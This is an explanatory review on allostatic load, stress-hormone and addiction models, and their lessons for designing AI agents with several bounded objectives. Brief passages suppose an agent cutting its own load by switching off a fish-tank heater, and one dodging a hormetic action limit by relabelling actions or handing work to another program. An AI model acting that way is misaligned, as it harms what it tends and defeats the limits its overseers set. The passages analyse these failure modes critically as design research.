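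Anticipation saves energy in the long run, as Sterling argues, because running from a predator takes less energy than healing a wound. But the body's anticipatory response uses energy whether or not the predator appears. Worry and rumination can trigger the same response when there is no predator, so they act as false forecasts that use a lot of energy.

Researchers can measure the extra energy a person uses during a short stress response from the oxygen they consume. In the studies that Bobba-Alves and colleagues review, men doing visual reasoning puzzles used up to 9 percent more energy. Twelve minutes of arithmetic under time pressure raised energy use by 13 percent, and arithmetic with competition and bursts of loud noise raised it by about 40 percent. The largest increase, 67 percent, came from half an hour of arithmetic combined with a test in which color names are printed in conflicting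 colors. Rats under mild, unpredictable stress for three weeks used about 12 percent more energy.

These experiments establish that mental stress takes energy, at least while it lasts, but not that the extra energy use makes people ill. Exercise is the obvious difficulty for the theory, because running raises energy use far more than arithmetic does, yet usually improves health. However, excessive exercise without enough recovery disrupts blood sugar control, so recovery may matter at least as much as the total energy used.

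### Stressed cells in a dish

Bobba-Alves, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Cellular allostatic load is linked to increased energy expenditure and accelerated biological aging*, tested the theory on human fibroblasts, which are cells of connective tissue. They took cells from three healthy donors and exposed some of them continuously to dexamethasone, a drug that acts like cortisol. They followed the cells for 150 to 250 days, until they almost stopped dividing. Compared with untreated cells from the same donors, the treated cells changed as follows on average:

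| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Energy use per unit of cell volume | +62% |
| Cell volume | −33% |
| Spare capacity of the mitochondria | +84% |
| Number of divisions before the cells stopped | −20% |

The treated cells also died at about three times the usual rate, although this began only after some 50 days.

Energy use rose less per cell than per unit of volume, because the treated cells were smaller. Multiplying the first two averages gives an increase of only about 8 percent per cell. Comparing by volume is still reasonable, since it is like measuring a person's energy use per kilogram.

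A further experiment tested whether the harm came from the mitochondria working harder or from the total energy used. The researchers added drugs that stopped the mitochondria from taking in their main fuels. The mitochondria produced 21 percent less energy, but the cells more than made up for it by other means, and their total energy use rose 79 percent above that of cells given dexamethasone alone. These cells stopped dividing even earlier, after 18.5 percent fewer divisions. This fits the view that total energy use does the damage, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that several metabolic drugs at once are bad for cells.

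Load can build up even while spare capacity rises. The treated cells could raise their energy output further than untreated cells could, yet they wore out sooner, so a cell's ability to respond at the time was a poor guide to how long it would last. Bobba-Alves, Sturm and colleagues interpret the extra capacity as preparation for future demands.

### How researchers count load

Researchers cannot measure allostatic load directly, so they estimate it by counting how many of a person's ordinary medical measurements look unhealthy. In *Self-Reported Health as Predictor of Allostatic Load and All-Cause Mortality*, Bruun-Rasmussen, Napolitano and colleagues (2024) did this for 14,104 adults in Lolland-Falster, a poorer part of Denmark.

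They started with ten biomarkers, which are measurements that indicate the body's state. Two relate to inflammation (C-reactive protein and albumin), five to metabolism (HDL and LDL cholesterol, triglycerides, long-term blood sugar and waist-to-hip ratio), and three to circulation (systolic blood pressure, diastolic blood pressure and pulse).

They then set separate cut-offs for men and women and for people above and below 60. For most of the biomarkers, the quarter of people with the highest values scored a point. For albumin and HDL cholesterol, low values are unhealthy, so the lowest quarter scored a point. For LDL cholesterol and both blood pressure readings, people at either extreme scored a point, because death rates rose at both ends. The points add up to an index from 0 to 10, on which 0 to 2 is low load, 3 or 4 is medium and 5 or more is high.

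Only those last three biomarkers work like bounded objectives, with a penalty for values that are too low or too high. The method also ranks people against one another. A quarter of the population scores a point on each of seven biomarkers, and half scores a point on each of the other three, so the average score is about 3.25 however healthy the population is. Fixed clinical cut-offs would avoid this, but when the researchers tried them, the index mostly predicted death less well.

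Other indices are scored differently. *Association between Neighborhood Context, Allostatic Load, and Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatosis Liver Disease*, a study of farmworkers in Arizona, gives half a point for a moderately risky value. It also adds half a point for people whose blood pressure, blood sugar or blood fats are normal while they take medication for them. This correction is sensible because a normal reading that depends on a drug differs from one the body maintains by itself.

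### Load and the risk of death

In Denmark, 456 of the participants died during a typical follow-up of 4.6 years. Bruun-Rasmussen and colleagues found that women with high load died at 2.40 times the rate of women with low load, and men with high load died at 1.78 times the rate of men with low load. These hazard ratios are adjusted for age, education, weight, smoking, heart disease, diabetes and cancer.

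Obeng-Gyasi and colleagues studied 4,459 women who had surgery for breast cancer at one hospital in Ohio between 2012 and 2020. They measured load with ten biomarkers that hospitals routinely collect, six of which were not in the Danish index. Of the women with high load, 180 died, compared with 99 in the slightly larger group with low load. The hazard ratio for death was 1.93 before adjustment and 1.46 after it, with a confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.93. A third of the patients lacked at least one biomarker, so the researchers estimated the missing values. Some measurements came up to six months after diagnosis, when the cancer or its treatment might have affected them.

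The largest of these studies shows how much the adjustments matter. Moore, Andrzejak and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring racial disparities on the association between allostatic load and cancer mortality*, followed 41,218 American adults from a national health survey, 2,559 of whom died of cancer by the end of 2019. They recalculated the ratio for high load as they allowed for more differences between the groups:

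| Differences taken into account | Ratio for cancer death |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| Age | 1.28 |
| Age, sex, race, income, education and survey period | 1.21 |
| All of these, plus smoking, past cancer and heart disease | 1.14 |

Age explained most of the apparent effect. People with high load averaged 53 years old and people with low load averaged 39, partly because the cut-offs were the same for all ages. The final ratio has a margin of error from 1.04 to 1.26, so a small association remains.

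Moore and colleagues put more weight on adults under 40, for whom the ratio was 1.80. That figure is based on 189 cancer deaths, and they do not list age among its adjustments. Even within this group, people with high load were older, with about 60 percent in their thirties compared with 36 percent of those with low load.

In *Comparative Evaluation of Metabolic Syndrome, Circadian Syndrome, and Allostatic Load Measures*, Ahmed, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used later rounds of the same survey to test whether load predicts death better than other summaries of health. They measured load with an index of eight biomarkers in 26,480 people. The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 1.25 for high load, 1.09 for metabolic syndrome (a standard diagnosis that combines waist size, blood pressure, blood sugar and blood fats) and 1.29 for circadian syndrome (which adds short sleep and symptoms of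 depression). Load therefore predicted death better than metabolic syndrome and about as well as circadian syndrome, although the groups of people were not identical.

### What the indices measure

In these studies, people with high scores die sooner, but it is less clear what the scores measure. Indices use from 6 to 24 biomarkers, and there is no agreed standard. The choice of biomarkers can reverse the relationship between load and age. In Moore and colleagues' study, high load was much more common among older people. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, 20 percent of those under 70 had high load, compared with 9 percent of those over 70. One likely reason is the kidney measurement. Moore and colleagues gave a point for high creatinine in the blood, which suggests failing kidneys, while Ahmed and colleagues gave one for high creatinine clearance, and clearance usually falls with age.

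The scores also partly measure existing disease. Doctors diagnose diabetes from high blood sugar, and high blood pressure is itself a disease, so an index that includes them would predict early death even if stress played no part. The original index covered the hormonal system, but none of the four indices in these mortality studies includes cortisol or adrenaline, so they measure possible consequences of a prolonged stress response and not the response itself. Each study also scored people only once, so it cannot show that anything accumulated.

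In Denmark, a single question asking people to rate their own health predicted death better than ten biomarkers did. Women who rated their health poor or very poor had a hazard ratio for death of 6.31 compared with women who rated it very good, and for men the ratio was 3.92. People presumably know about illnesses and symptoms that a blood test misses. The biomarkers may still indicate what to treat, but predicting death is a weak test of whether an index measures the wear caused by regulation.

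Chamberlain, Ackermann and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an epigenetic signature of allostatic load*, tried to create a standard measure from a single blood sample. Using data from a Swiss study of families, they looked for chemical tags on DNA associated with high load and combined 32 of them into a score. The score accounted for 59 percent of the variation in load among the Swiss participants, but this figure includes people whose data the researchers used to build the score. A version with 23 tags accounted for 16 percent in a group of Scots aged about 70, whose load the researchers calculated with a different index.

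The DNA score nevertheless predicted death among the Scots better than their load index did, with a hazard ratio of 1.68 per standard deviation. Because the score matches load only loosely but predicts death well, it may be measuring something broader, such as aging. Using it could make studies easier to compare, but it would not establish what they are measuring.

Another approach is to measure effort while it happens. *Advancing the allostatic load model in military training research* describes a study in which recruits wore wrist devices that estimated their energy use. Those who developed overuse injuries had higher and more variable energy use than those who did not. The review identifies no other such study. Hard training could have caused both the energy use and the injuries.

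Day objects that homeostasis already implies a cost, but this is a criticism of the term "allostatic load" more than of the idea that regulation causes wear. Day is right that wear does not distinguish allostasis from homeostasis, because an overworked effector wears out whether feedback or a forecast drives it. This makes the idea more useful to a designer, since it applies to every kind of control.

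### Two tanks at 25 degrees

Two fish tanks illustrate the lesson for designers. Each tank loses 1 unit of heat for every degree the room is colder than the water, and its heater can supply at most 10 units. The controllers use a running total of past errors, so they hold the water at exactly 25 degrees. One tank is in a 24-degree room and needs 1 unit of heat, while the other is in a 16-degree room and needs 9.

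The two controllers would score equally well on water temperature, but the first has a margin of 9 units and the second a margin of 1. If both rooms become 3 degrees colder, the first heater goes from 1 unit to 4 and the water stays at 25. The second would have to supply 12 units but can supply only 10, so the water falls to 23.

High effort doesn't always mean a small margin. Suppose the tank in the 24-degree room also has a badly set cooler, so the heater supplies 9 units while the cooler removes 8. The heater is close to its limit, but switching off the cooler would restore the full margin at once. Ramsay and Woods count this kind of competition between effectors as a source of allostatic load.

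The margin can also shrink while effort stays the same. Suppose that, as in the reactive scope model, hard use lowers the limit. A heater loses 0.05 units of capacity a day for every unit of output above 5. The one in the cold room then wears out like this:

| Day | Water | Heater output | Capacity | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
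| 10 | 24.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |

For five days the heater's capacity changes while the temperature and output stay the same. Nobody can measure the capacity from normal operation, so the owner would have to run the heater briefly at full power from time to time, much as a doctor puts a patient on a treadmill to test the heart.

Even the margin is an incomplete measure, since the fibroblasts' spare capacity rose while their remaining life fell. A designer who knows that a part wears out should also record its cumulative use, rather than rely only on how well it performs under heavy load.

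### Load in software

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes building this kind of record into artificial agents. Interoception is the body's sensing of its own internal state. In the framework, an agent has internal variables with preferred ranges, such as its energy, its temperature, the strain on its motors or its "cumulative internal cost". The agent's reward at each step is

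r = r_task − λ Σ ρᵢ Φ(vᵢ)

Here r_task is the reward for doing the agent's job, vᵢ is one of the internal variables, Φ is the penalty when that variable leaves its range, ρᵢ is the variable's weight, and λ sets how much the internal state matters overall. Another signal predicts threats to these variables and makes the agent more cautious before the variables leave their ranges.

Candia-Rivera suggests that this reward may prevent success at the task from making up for serious internal trouble. Subtracting penalties is not enough to prevent this, because if λ is 1 and the penalties total 6, a task worth 10 still leaves the agent 4 ahead. The framework also describes hard limits that override other goals, and these would prevent the trade-off.

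The framework leaves open how the cumulative cost should build up and fade. One simple rule is to add any effort above 5 units each hour and let a tenth of the existing total drain away:

L(t+1) = 0.9 L(t) + max(0, u(t) − 5)

Here L is the load and u is the effort. An agent that always works at 1 unit has no load. If it works at 9 units for one hour in every ten, and at 1 unit otherwise, its load settles into a cycle between about 2.4 and 6.1. If it works at 9 units all the time, its load passes 20 in the seventh hour and approaches 40. An alarm set at 20 would therefore go off under constant strain but not under occasional bursts. The numbers are arbitrary, but the designer of any such rule has to choose how much effort is harmless and how fast the agent recovers, and physiology provides no general value for either.

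Candia-Rivera proposes tests but does not report results. Researchers would subject agents to sudden strain, noisy sensors or scarce resources, then measure how often the internal variables leave their ranges and how quickly they return. They would compare the complete agent with versions missing one or more parts. This design is better than that of most simulations so far because it could show which part is responsible for any benefit.

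Before running such a test, a designer has to decide what load means for the agent. For a robot the answer is fairly clear, since motors wear and batteries lose capacity with each charge. The answer is less clear for a program, because running it for a year doesn't wear out its code, and restarting it or copying it to another machine can remove whatever had accumulated in its memory.

Some things do build up around a program, however. Unfinished work piles up, logs fill a disk, and an agent with a fixed budget has less money after every purchase. An agent that relies on a language model can take in only limited text at once, and the record of a long task gradually uses up that space. Its quick fixes to meet a deadline may leave repairs for other people. The people who review its alerts get tired, which is load in the literal sense.

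These forms of load behave differently from one another and from tissue damage. A restart clears memory but doesn't return money or undo a bad repair. Energy is a rough common unit for many of the body's loads, but a full disk and a tired reviewer have no common unit. A single load score for an agent would therefore have the same weakness as the medical indices, because it would depend on what somebody chose to count. Separate readings are more work to follow but easier to interpret.

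Making the agent itself reduce its load is also risky. In the 16-degree room, each unit of heat makes the water one degree warmer. If the agent's penalty for a unit of effort is larger than its penalty for a degree of cold, it does best by switching the heater off and letting the water fall to 16, which would bring the load to zero but endanger the fish. It is probably safer to report effort and margin to an overseer, who can move the tank or buy a bigger heater.

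## How adaptive regulation becomes chronic disorder

Regulation can go wrong over time through wear, but also when a body adapts so thoroughly to a long demand that it settles at a harmful level or keeps responding after the demand has ended. Doctors may find no broken part, because each organ is responding normally to the signals it receives.

### High blood pressure

Most people with high blood pressure have no obvious cause for it, such as a narrowed kidney artery, and doctors call their condition essential hypertension. Sterling's explanation, in Schulkin's volume, begins with the brain repeatedly predicting a need for high pressure because the person's life keeps requiring vigilance. The brain raises the pressure the same way it does during an ordinary day, by acting on the heart, vessels and kidneys together and overriding the reflexes that would resist the rise.

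Sterling argues that if the demand persists, all of these mechanisms reset to work at the new level. The muscle in the vessel walls thickens, which keeps the vessels narrow. The kidneys start to need a higher pressure to excrete the same amount of salt. The pressure sensors in the arteries also shift, as sensors do when their usual inputs change. They then register a return to the old pressure as a fall, and the reflexes that used to resist high pressure start to maintain it.

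Some of this has experimental support. When John Mason's group required monkeys to pay attention for prolonged periods, the animals' blood pressure stayed high. This shows that the brain can keep blood pressure up, but not that it starts most cases of hypertension in people.

The main rival explanation places the cause in the kidneys and blood vessels rather than the brain. According to *Allostasis*, the standard view attributes essential hypertension to too much salt water in too small a set of vessels. Guyton considered the kidneys decisive. Healthy kidneys respond to a rise in pressure by excreting more salt and water until the pressure falls, so he reasoned that hypertension can last only if the kidneys have changed. Sterling can accept this and add that the brain changed them. Ramsay and Woods hold a third view, that chronic hypertension is a new balance point reflecting the effect of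 stress on many separate effectors, with no raised target.

These explanations are hard to tell apart in someone who has had high blood pressure for years, because by then the vessels, kidneys and sensors all help keep it high, whichever changed first.

### Opponent processes in addiction

In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that the brain automatically dampens strong feelings. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* explains how their theory applies to drugs. The pleasure of the drug, which they called the a-process, comes on quickly and matches the strength and duration of the dose. It is followed by an unpleasant b-process, which starts and fades slowly and grows with repeated use, while the pleasure shrinks.

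A simple example shows how this can trap someone. Suppose a dose raises a person's mood by 3 points for one hour, then lowers it by 1 point in each of the next five hours. A person who takes a dose every hour has a mood of 3 in the first hour, then 2, 1, 0 and −1, and stays at −2 from the sixth hour on. If they stop, their mood drops to −5 in the next hour and recovers by a point an hour. Another dose therefore feels better than none, although they would be at 0 if they had never started. They lose 15 points in total by stopping and 2 points an hour by continuing, so stopping is the better choice for anyone who looks at least eight hours ahead. In Solomon and Corbit's theory the trap is worse, because the b-process also grows.

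In their theory of addiction, George Koob and Michel Le Moal use "allostasis" for a disordered state in which a person's baseline mood has moved and does not return to normal. As Ramsay and Woods explain the theory, a drug activates "anti-reward" responses that limit its pleasure. Koob and Le Moal call it homeostasis when these responses only balance the drug. With continued use, the responses overcompensate, and the person feels bad enough to take more of the drug, which strengthens the responses further. *The dark side of emotion* adds that the brain's reward system weakens while its stress systems become more active, and that both changes drive further use.

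A recent study of alcohol in rats, *Motivating Effects of Negative-hedonic Valence Encoded in Engrams*, fits this account. Nondependent rats were in a positive state while they drank, and dependent rats were in a strongly negative state during withdrawal. Drinking brought the dependent rats relief, which presumably made alcohol more attractive to them.

That study does not show that a response can overcompensate while the drug is still present. The best evidence for this comes from a pain experiment that Ramsay and Woods describe. Fourteen rats had a pump under the skin that continuously released the opioid fentanyl, and 13 had a pump that released salt water. The researchers pressed on each rat's paw until it cried out. At first the rats on fentanyl tolerated more pressure than the rats on salt water. Days later, with the pumps still running, they tolerated less. Withdrawal cannot explain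 the reversal, since the supply of the drug never fell.

People on long-term methadone, another opioid, show a similar pattern. They are most sensitive to pain when the level of the drug in their blood peaks, and those on higher doses tolerate less pain. But the doses weren't assigned at random, so people who feel more pain may need more methadone.

The theory faces several objections as an explanation of addiction. It assumes that the brain regulates pleasure much as it regulates temperature, and researchers can only infer a rat's mood from its behavior. It also has difficulty explaining why people relapse long after withdrawal has passed. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge propose instead that drugs make the brain more responsive to anything associated with them, so a person can crave a drug without feeling bad beforehand or enjoying it afterward. Both processes could operate in the same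 person.

### Rats that overheat on nitrous oxide

Researchers have studied the same kind of reversal with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, partly because temperature is much easier to measure than pleasure. A rat that breathes a high concentration for the first time cools down. After several sessions its temperature stays normal, and after more sessions it rises.

Kaiyala and Ramsay (2018), in *Concentration-related metabolic rate and behavioral thermoregulatory adaptations to serial administrations*, tested how this depends on the dose. They divided 72 rats into six groups that breathed 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 percent nitrous oxide, always with the normal amount of oxygen. Each rat had twelve three-hour sessions, on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a sealed chamber at about 22 °C. An implant recorded its core temperature, and its oxygen use indicated how much heat it produced.

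In the three groups with the highest doses, the same gas had a very different effect by the last session:

| Nitrous oxide | Change in core temperature, first to twelfth session | Change in heat production |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | +0.75 °C | +0.24 watts |
| 60% | +1.47 °C | +0.50 watts |
| 75% | +2.18 °C | +0.63 watts |

These figures compare the two sessions, so part of each rise comes from losing the original cooling. The rest is real overheating, which Kaiyala and Ramsay found at 45 percent and above.

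They then put each rat in a long alley that was 8 °C at one end and 38 °C at the other, and gave it the gas again. The rats in the three high-dose groups moved to cooler places but still warmed up somewhat. Kaiyala and Ramsay conclude that the rats' behavior and their internal heat production worked against each other. The rats also ran around more in the alley, which probably produced some of the extra heat.

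Learning may contribute, since every session began at noon and the sessions before the alley took place in the same kind of chamber. But the rats overheated in the alley too, so the response did not depend entirely on the chamber. Ramsay and Woods also argue that a learned response should cancel a disturbance, not keep exceeding it for as long as the disturbance lasts. No one has identified what changes in the rats between the first session and the twelfth.

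A normal temperature can conceal a lot of regulatory activity. In earlier work by the same group, rats first exposed to 30 or 50 percent nitrous oxide kept a steady core temperature only because they produced enough extra heat to match the extra heat they were losing. At 60 percent, some rats barely cooled. These rats were reacting strongly to the gas even though they looked insensitive to it, and they later gave themselves more of it than other rats did when they had the chance.

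The result may not extend to people. *Nitrous oxide consistently attenuates thermogenic and thermoperceptual responses to repetitive cold stress* reports that 30 percent nitrous oxide weakened volunteers' defenses against cold, and that repeated exposure within about ten hours did not restore them. But the dose was lower than those that made the rats overheat, and the rats had four weeks to adapt.

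### Glands that grow under stress

The stress hormone cortisol is the best case for studying the mechanism, because researchers know what the slow change is. The hypothalamus, a brain region, releases the hormone CRH. CRH makes cells in the pituitary gland release ACTH, and ACTH makes the adrenal glands release cortisol. Cortisol suppresses both CRH and ACTH, forming a feedback loop. The three hormones have half-lives of 4, 20 and 80 minutes, so in the standard model their levels return to normal within hours after a stressful period ends.

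Recovery can take months in patients. Doctors test the system by injecting CRH and measuring the response. Just after a long period of strain, cortisol is high and the ACTH response is weak. Some weeks later, cortisol is normal but the ACTH response is still weak, which is puzzling because ACTH controls cortisol.

Karin, Raz and colleagues (2020), in *A new model for the HPA axis explains dysregulation of stress hormones*, explain it by the size of the glands. CRH and ACTH make the cells they act on grow as well as release hormones. Let P be the mass of the pituitary cells that make ACTH, and A the mass of the adrenal cells that make cortisol:

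dP/dt = P(k₁ × CRH − w₁)

dA/dt = A(k₂ × ACTH − w₂)

The k terms set how strongly each hormone promotes growth, and the w terms set how fast cells disappear, with half-lives of about one and two weeks. The glands stop changing only when CRH equals w₁/k₁ and ACTH equals w₂/k₂. Neither value depends on stress, so CRH and ACTH return to normal however long the stress lasts, while the extra demand enlarges the adrenal glands and raises cortisol.

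A simplified version, which leaves out a receptor that matters mainly at high cortisol levels, makes this easy to follow. If every quantity has a normal value of 1, cortisol equals √(stress × P × A) and ACTH equals √(stress × P/A). With the model's own rates of cell loss, a long period at four times the normal stress goes like this:

| Stage | Stress | P | A | ACTH | Cortisol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
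| Before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stress begins | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Glands have adapted | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Stress ends | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Four weeks later | 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Three months later | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Measuring only ACTH during the third stage would miss the problem, because ACTH is normal even though the adrenal glands are four times their normal size. After four weeks of recovery, cortisol is also normal, but only because the enlarged adrenal glands compensate for a shrunken pituitary. The adrenals and pituitary follow their ordinary growth rules throughout.

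Karin and colleagues found the same order of recovery in older studies of patients. Pregnancy raises cortisol because the placenta makes CRH. Three weeks after giving birth, women had normal cortisol but a weak ACTH response, and by twelve weeks both were normal. People recovering from anorexia or heavy drinking also went through this middle stage, although nobody had followed the drinkers long enough to see the last stage. When Karin and colleagues replaced gland growth with other slow changes, such as a loss of sensitivity to cortisol, none produced the middle stage.

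The patient groups were small, with 5 to 20 people where the studies gave a number, and the researchers designed the model to explain this pattern. *Timescales of Human Hair Cortisol Dynamics* (Maimon, Milo and colleagues, 2020) tested the model against cortisol in hair. Hair grows about a centimeter a month and retains cortisol, so 12 centimeters record roughly a year. In 55 healthy people, cortisol varied by about 22 percent around each person's baseline, and the strongest rhythm they could detect had a period of a year, even after they corrected for the seasons. Random stress produced a similar rhythm in the model with growing glands but not in the standard model. However, each record had only six points, and Maimon and colleagues acknowledge that stressful events may themselves come in slow waves.

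The model also provides a possible basis for the b-process. Pituitary cells release beta-endorphin, one of the body's own opioids, together with ACTH. If beta-endorphin behaves like ACTH, a person who stops drinking would have too little of it for weeks. Karin, Raz and Alon (2021), in *An opponent process for alcohol addiction*, use this to explain both tolerance and withdrawal. In their model, beta-endorphin release depends on the relative rather than absolute size of a change, which helps with learning but makes the system prone to addiction.

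### Running totals and windup

Under the growth rule, the logarithm of each gland's size is a running total of how far the hormone that drives it has been above its resting level, and for how long. Karin and colleagues point out that this is integral feedback, the same principle as integral control. Controllers of this kind have a characteristic fault that engineers call integral windup. When the effector is already at its limit, the error remains and the total keeps growing, although a larger total has no further effect.

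Suppose a heater can supply at most 10 units, and each unit keeps the water one degree warmer than the room. The target is 25 degrees. Every hour the controller adds half of the error to its running total, and the heater supplies that total, up to its limit. In a 13-degree room the heater runs at full power and the water reaches only 23 degrees, so the total rises by 1 every hour. If the total starts at 10, it is 20 after ten hours. The water temperature and heater output stay constant during those hours, so the rise can't be detected from either reading.

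Then the room warms to 20 degrees, and the heater should drop to 5 units. The table compares this controller with one that stops adding to its total once the heater reaches its limit:

| Hours after the room warms | Water, total of 20 | Water, total held at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 30 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 30 | 25.3 |
| 6 | 26.3 | 25.1 |

The first controller keeps the fish at 30 degrees until its total drops below 10. If the cold had lasted 40 hours instead of 10, the total would have reached 50, and the heater would have stayed at full power for 16 hours before the total returned to 10. The harm depends on how long the cold lasted, and nobody could work that out from the water temperature or the heater's output when the room warmed.

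A healthy gland's growth removes the error that drives it and then stops, so the comparison is inexact. It is closer for a tumor that releases ACTH and does not respond to cortisol. Milo, Nir Halber and colleagues (2025) added such a tumor to the model in *Hormone circuit explains why most HPA drugs fail for mood disorders*. In the model, the healthy pituitary cells shrink to compensate, and while they can, hormone levels stay normal and the patient has no symptoms. Once those cells have almost disappeared, ACTH rises above its resting level and stays there, so the adrenal glands keep growing until something else limits them. After surgeons remove such a tumor, patients often have too little cortisol for many months, which fits the time the shrunken cells need to grow back.

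In each of these disorders, a fast response seems to keep conditions tolerable while a slower process adapts to the effort. The slow change then outlasts its cause or makes the response stronger than the situation requires. The evidence for this pattern is good for the stress hormones. The pattern is plausible for blood pressure, where several slow changes occur and researchers dispute their order. In the nitrous oxide experiments, the slow change is only inferred from the results.

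### Failures to expect in adaptive agents

An artificial agent could develop the same problem if some part of it adapts slowly to the agent's own effort, such as a learned estimate of how urgent its work is, a budget that grows when it runs short, or a file of notes on what has worked. A language model with fixed weights does not adapt slowly itself, but the notes, queues and budgets around it can change, and the developer can change the next version by training it on the agent's records.

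The most direct prediction is that an agent will overreact when a long demand ends. An agent that has spent months raising its estimate of urgency would keep interrupting people and buying extra computing power for some time afterward. The overreaction should last longer after a longer demand, even if the agent's performance looked the same throughout.

Another likely failure is an alarm that adapts to the problem, as the pressure sensors do in Sterling's account. Suppose an agent that looks after a fish tank raises an alarm when oxygen is 20 percent below its average for the past 30 days. If oxygen falls by 1 percent a day, it is never more than about 15 percent below that average, so the alarm still has not gone off after 70 days, when the tank has lost half its oxygen. A second alarm with a fixed threshold would prevent this.

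These predictions come from arithmetic and analogy. Khan's simulation switched between plenty and scarcity, but Khan did not report how long the agents took to recover. A useful experiment would put the same heavy demand on an agent for 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, remove it, and time the return to normal. If recovery took longer after a longer demand, the agent would have a slow variable that its designer would need to find. It is unknown whether language-model agents recover more slowly after longer demands.

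### Hormetic alignment

*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry et al., 2025) proposes using opponent processes as a safeguard. It starts from hormesis, a pattern in which a little of something is beneficial and a lot is harmful, and proposes that an AI system value repeatable actions in the same way. Its example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it was given no stopping point.

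In hormetic alignment, each action produces a short benefit (the a-process) and a longer, weaker harm (the b-process). If the agent acts rarely, the harm fades before the next action and the total value is positive. If it acts often, the harms pile up and the total becomes negative. The agent has a database of these values for different actions. Before it acts, it looks up similar actions, or asks a person if there are none. It then calculates the rate at which an action is most valuable and the rate at which its value reaches zero, and chooses the action with the best combination of the two.

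They demonstrated the method on a small office that needs 0.015 paperclips a minute, or about one an hour. They adjusted one setting of the b-process by hand until the most valuable rate matched this figure, which gave an upper limit of about 0.025 a minute. For an office that needs a single batch of five, changing the same setting gave a limit of 12.

These results come from simulations of the value formula, with no trained agent. They show that someone who already knows the right number of paperclips can choose settings that produce it. The limits also need checking. With the paper's listed settings and a dose size of 1, the published formula gives a limit of about 0.009 a minute instead of 0.025, perhaps because the simulation scales each dose differently.

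The idea has some merit because it makes an agent consider how often it has recently taken an action, which a rule about single actions does not. But the agent might avoid the limit by treating a slightly different action as new or by having another program do the work. Henry and colleagues recognize part of this problem and suggest that the system ask for human help with unfamiliar actions.

Addiction raises a more basic worry, because the b-process is the reason to take another dose. In the example with hourly doses, a person who looked only one hour ahead would keep going, because another dose gave −2 and stopping gave −5. An agent that valued its own state this way and did not look far ahead could get into the same cycle. Henry and colleagues avoid this in theory by summing the effects over a long period, but their simulations do not test whether a learning agent would do so. A plain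 cap on paperclips would be easier to check, although somebody would have to set a cap for every kind of action.

### Treating the source or clamping the variable

If a disorder comes from adaptation to a demand, a doctor can reduce the demand or use a drug to force the affected variable back to normal. Sterling calls the second approach clamping, and expects the body to work against it. One of his examples of reducing the demand is a diabetic child whose relapses stopped after family therapy. For hypertension, *Allostasis* recommends lowering the demands on people and giving them more control over their lives, so that the brain predicts less need for pressure. The brain then relaxes the blood vessels, makes the kidneys retain less salt, and reduces the appetite for salt, all together.

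The stress-hormone model shows how a clamp can fail. Suppose the person in the earlier table is under lasting stress, with cortisol at 4, and takes a drug that halves the cortisol each adrenal cell makes. In the simplified version, cortisol falls at once to 2.8. ACTH then rises, the adrenal glands double in size, and cortisol returns to 4 within weeks or months. If the person stops taking the drug, the enlarged glands raise cortisol to 5.7 until they shrink again.

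Milo and colleagues checked every point in the model at which a drug could act. Drugs aimed at ACTH or cortisol lost their effect once the glands had adapted. Reducing stress worked, and so did drugs that reduce CRH or its effect on the pituitary, because the glands cannot compensate for a change in the signal that controls their size. However, cortisol rose again soon after the simulated drug treatment stopped, because the stress remained.

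Trials in people with depression only partly fit these predictions. Drugs that block the cortisol receptor raised cortisol, as the model predicts. Drugs that stop the body from making cortisol had mixed results. One drug that blocks the CRH receptor lowered both cortisol and depression scores in a study of 24 patients, but researchers ended a trial of another early because the drug had no significant effect on depression. Antibodies against CRH, which the model favors, have been tested only in mice. A drug could also lower cortisol without improving mood, so a failed depression trial is weak evidence about the glands.

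Clamping often helps patients. The cortisol drugs that have had disappointing results in depression work in people whose tumors make too much of the hormone, because the tumor does not respond to the feedback that would otherwise undo the treatment. Large trials have found that blood pressure drugs prevent strokes and heart attacks, even though they leave the patient's job and neighborhood unchanged. Sterling himself accepts that a dangerous change in a variable such as the brain's oxygen supply needs immediate treatment at the lowest level. Social demands are also hard to change, while a doctor can prescribe a pill right away.

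A designer has a similar choice with an agent that sends too many urgent messages. A limit of ten a day is a clamp that takes effect immediately, so it is the right first step if the messages are doing harm. But if the agent treats every unsent message as a sign that it should try harder, it may start marking all ten as emergencies, or send a burst when somebody lifts the limit. The designer can prevent this with the standard fix for windup, which is to stop the agent's estimate of urgency from rising while the limit is in force. The designer can then look for what is causing the messages.

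## Rules for balancing several bounded objectives

Even if every target is sensible and every control loop works, an agent with several needs still has to divide its effort among them, which it does using an aggregation rule. The rules differ most when the agent doesn't have enough effort to meet every need, which is also when a bad choice does the most harm.

Suppose an agent has ten units of effort a day to divide between two needs, A and B. Both start at zero, and each unit spent on a need raises its level by one. A matters slightly more, so its weight is 1 and B's is 0.9.

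### Weighted sums

The simplest rule multiplies each level by its weight and adds the results. If a and b are the two levels, the agent maximizes a + 0.9b. A unit always adds 1 to the score in A and 0.9 in B, so all ten units go to A, for a score of 10. An even split scores 9.5. If B's weight rises to 1.1, all ten units go to B instead.

The weighted sum is popular in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) calls it the most common way to state preferences in advance. Weighted rewards still add up over time, so designers can use standard learning algorithms. The rule also suits objectives that share a unit, such as money.

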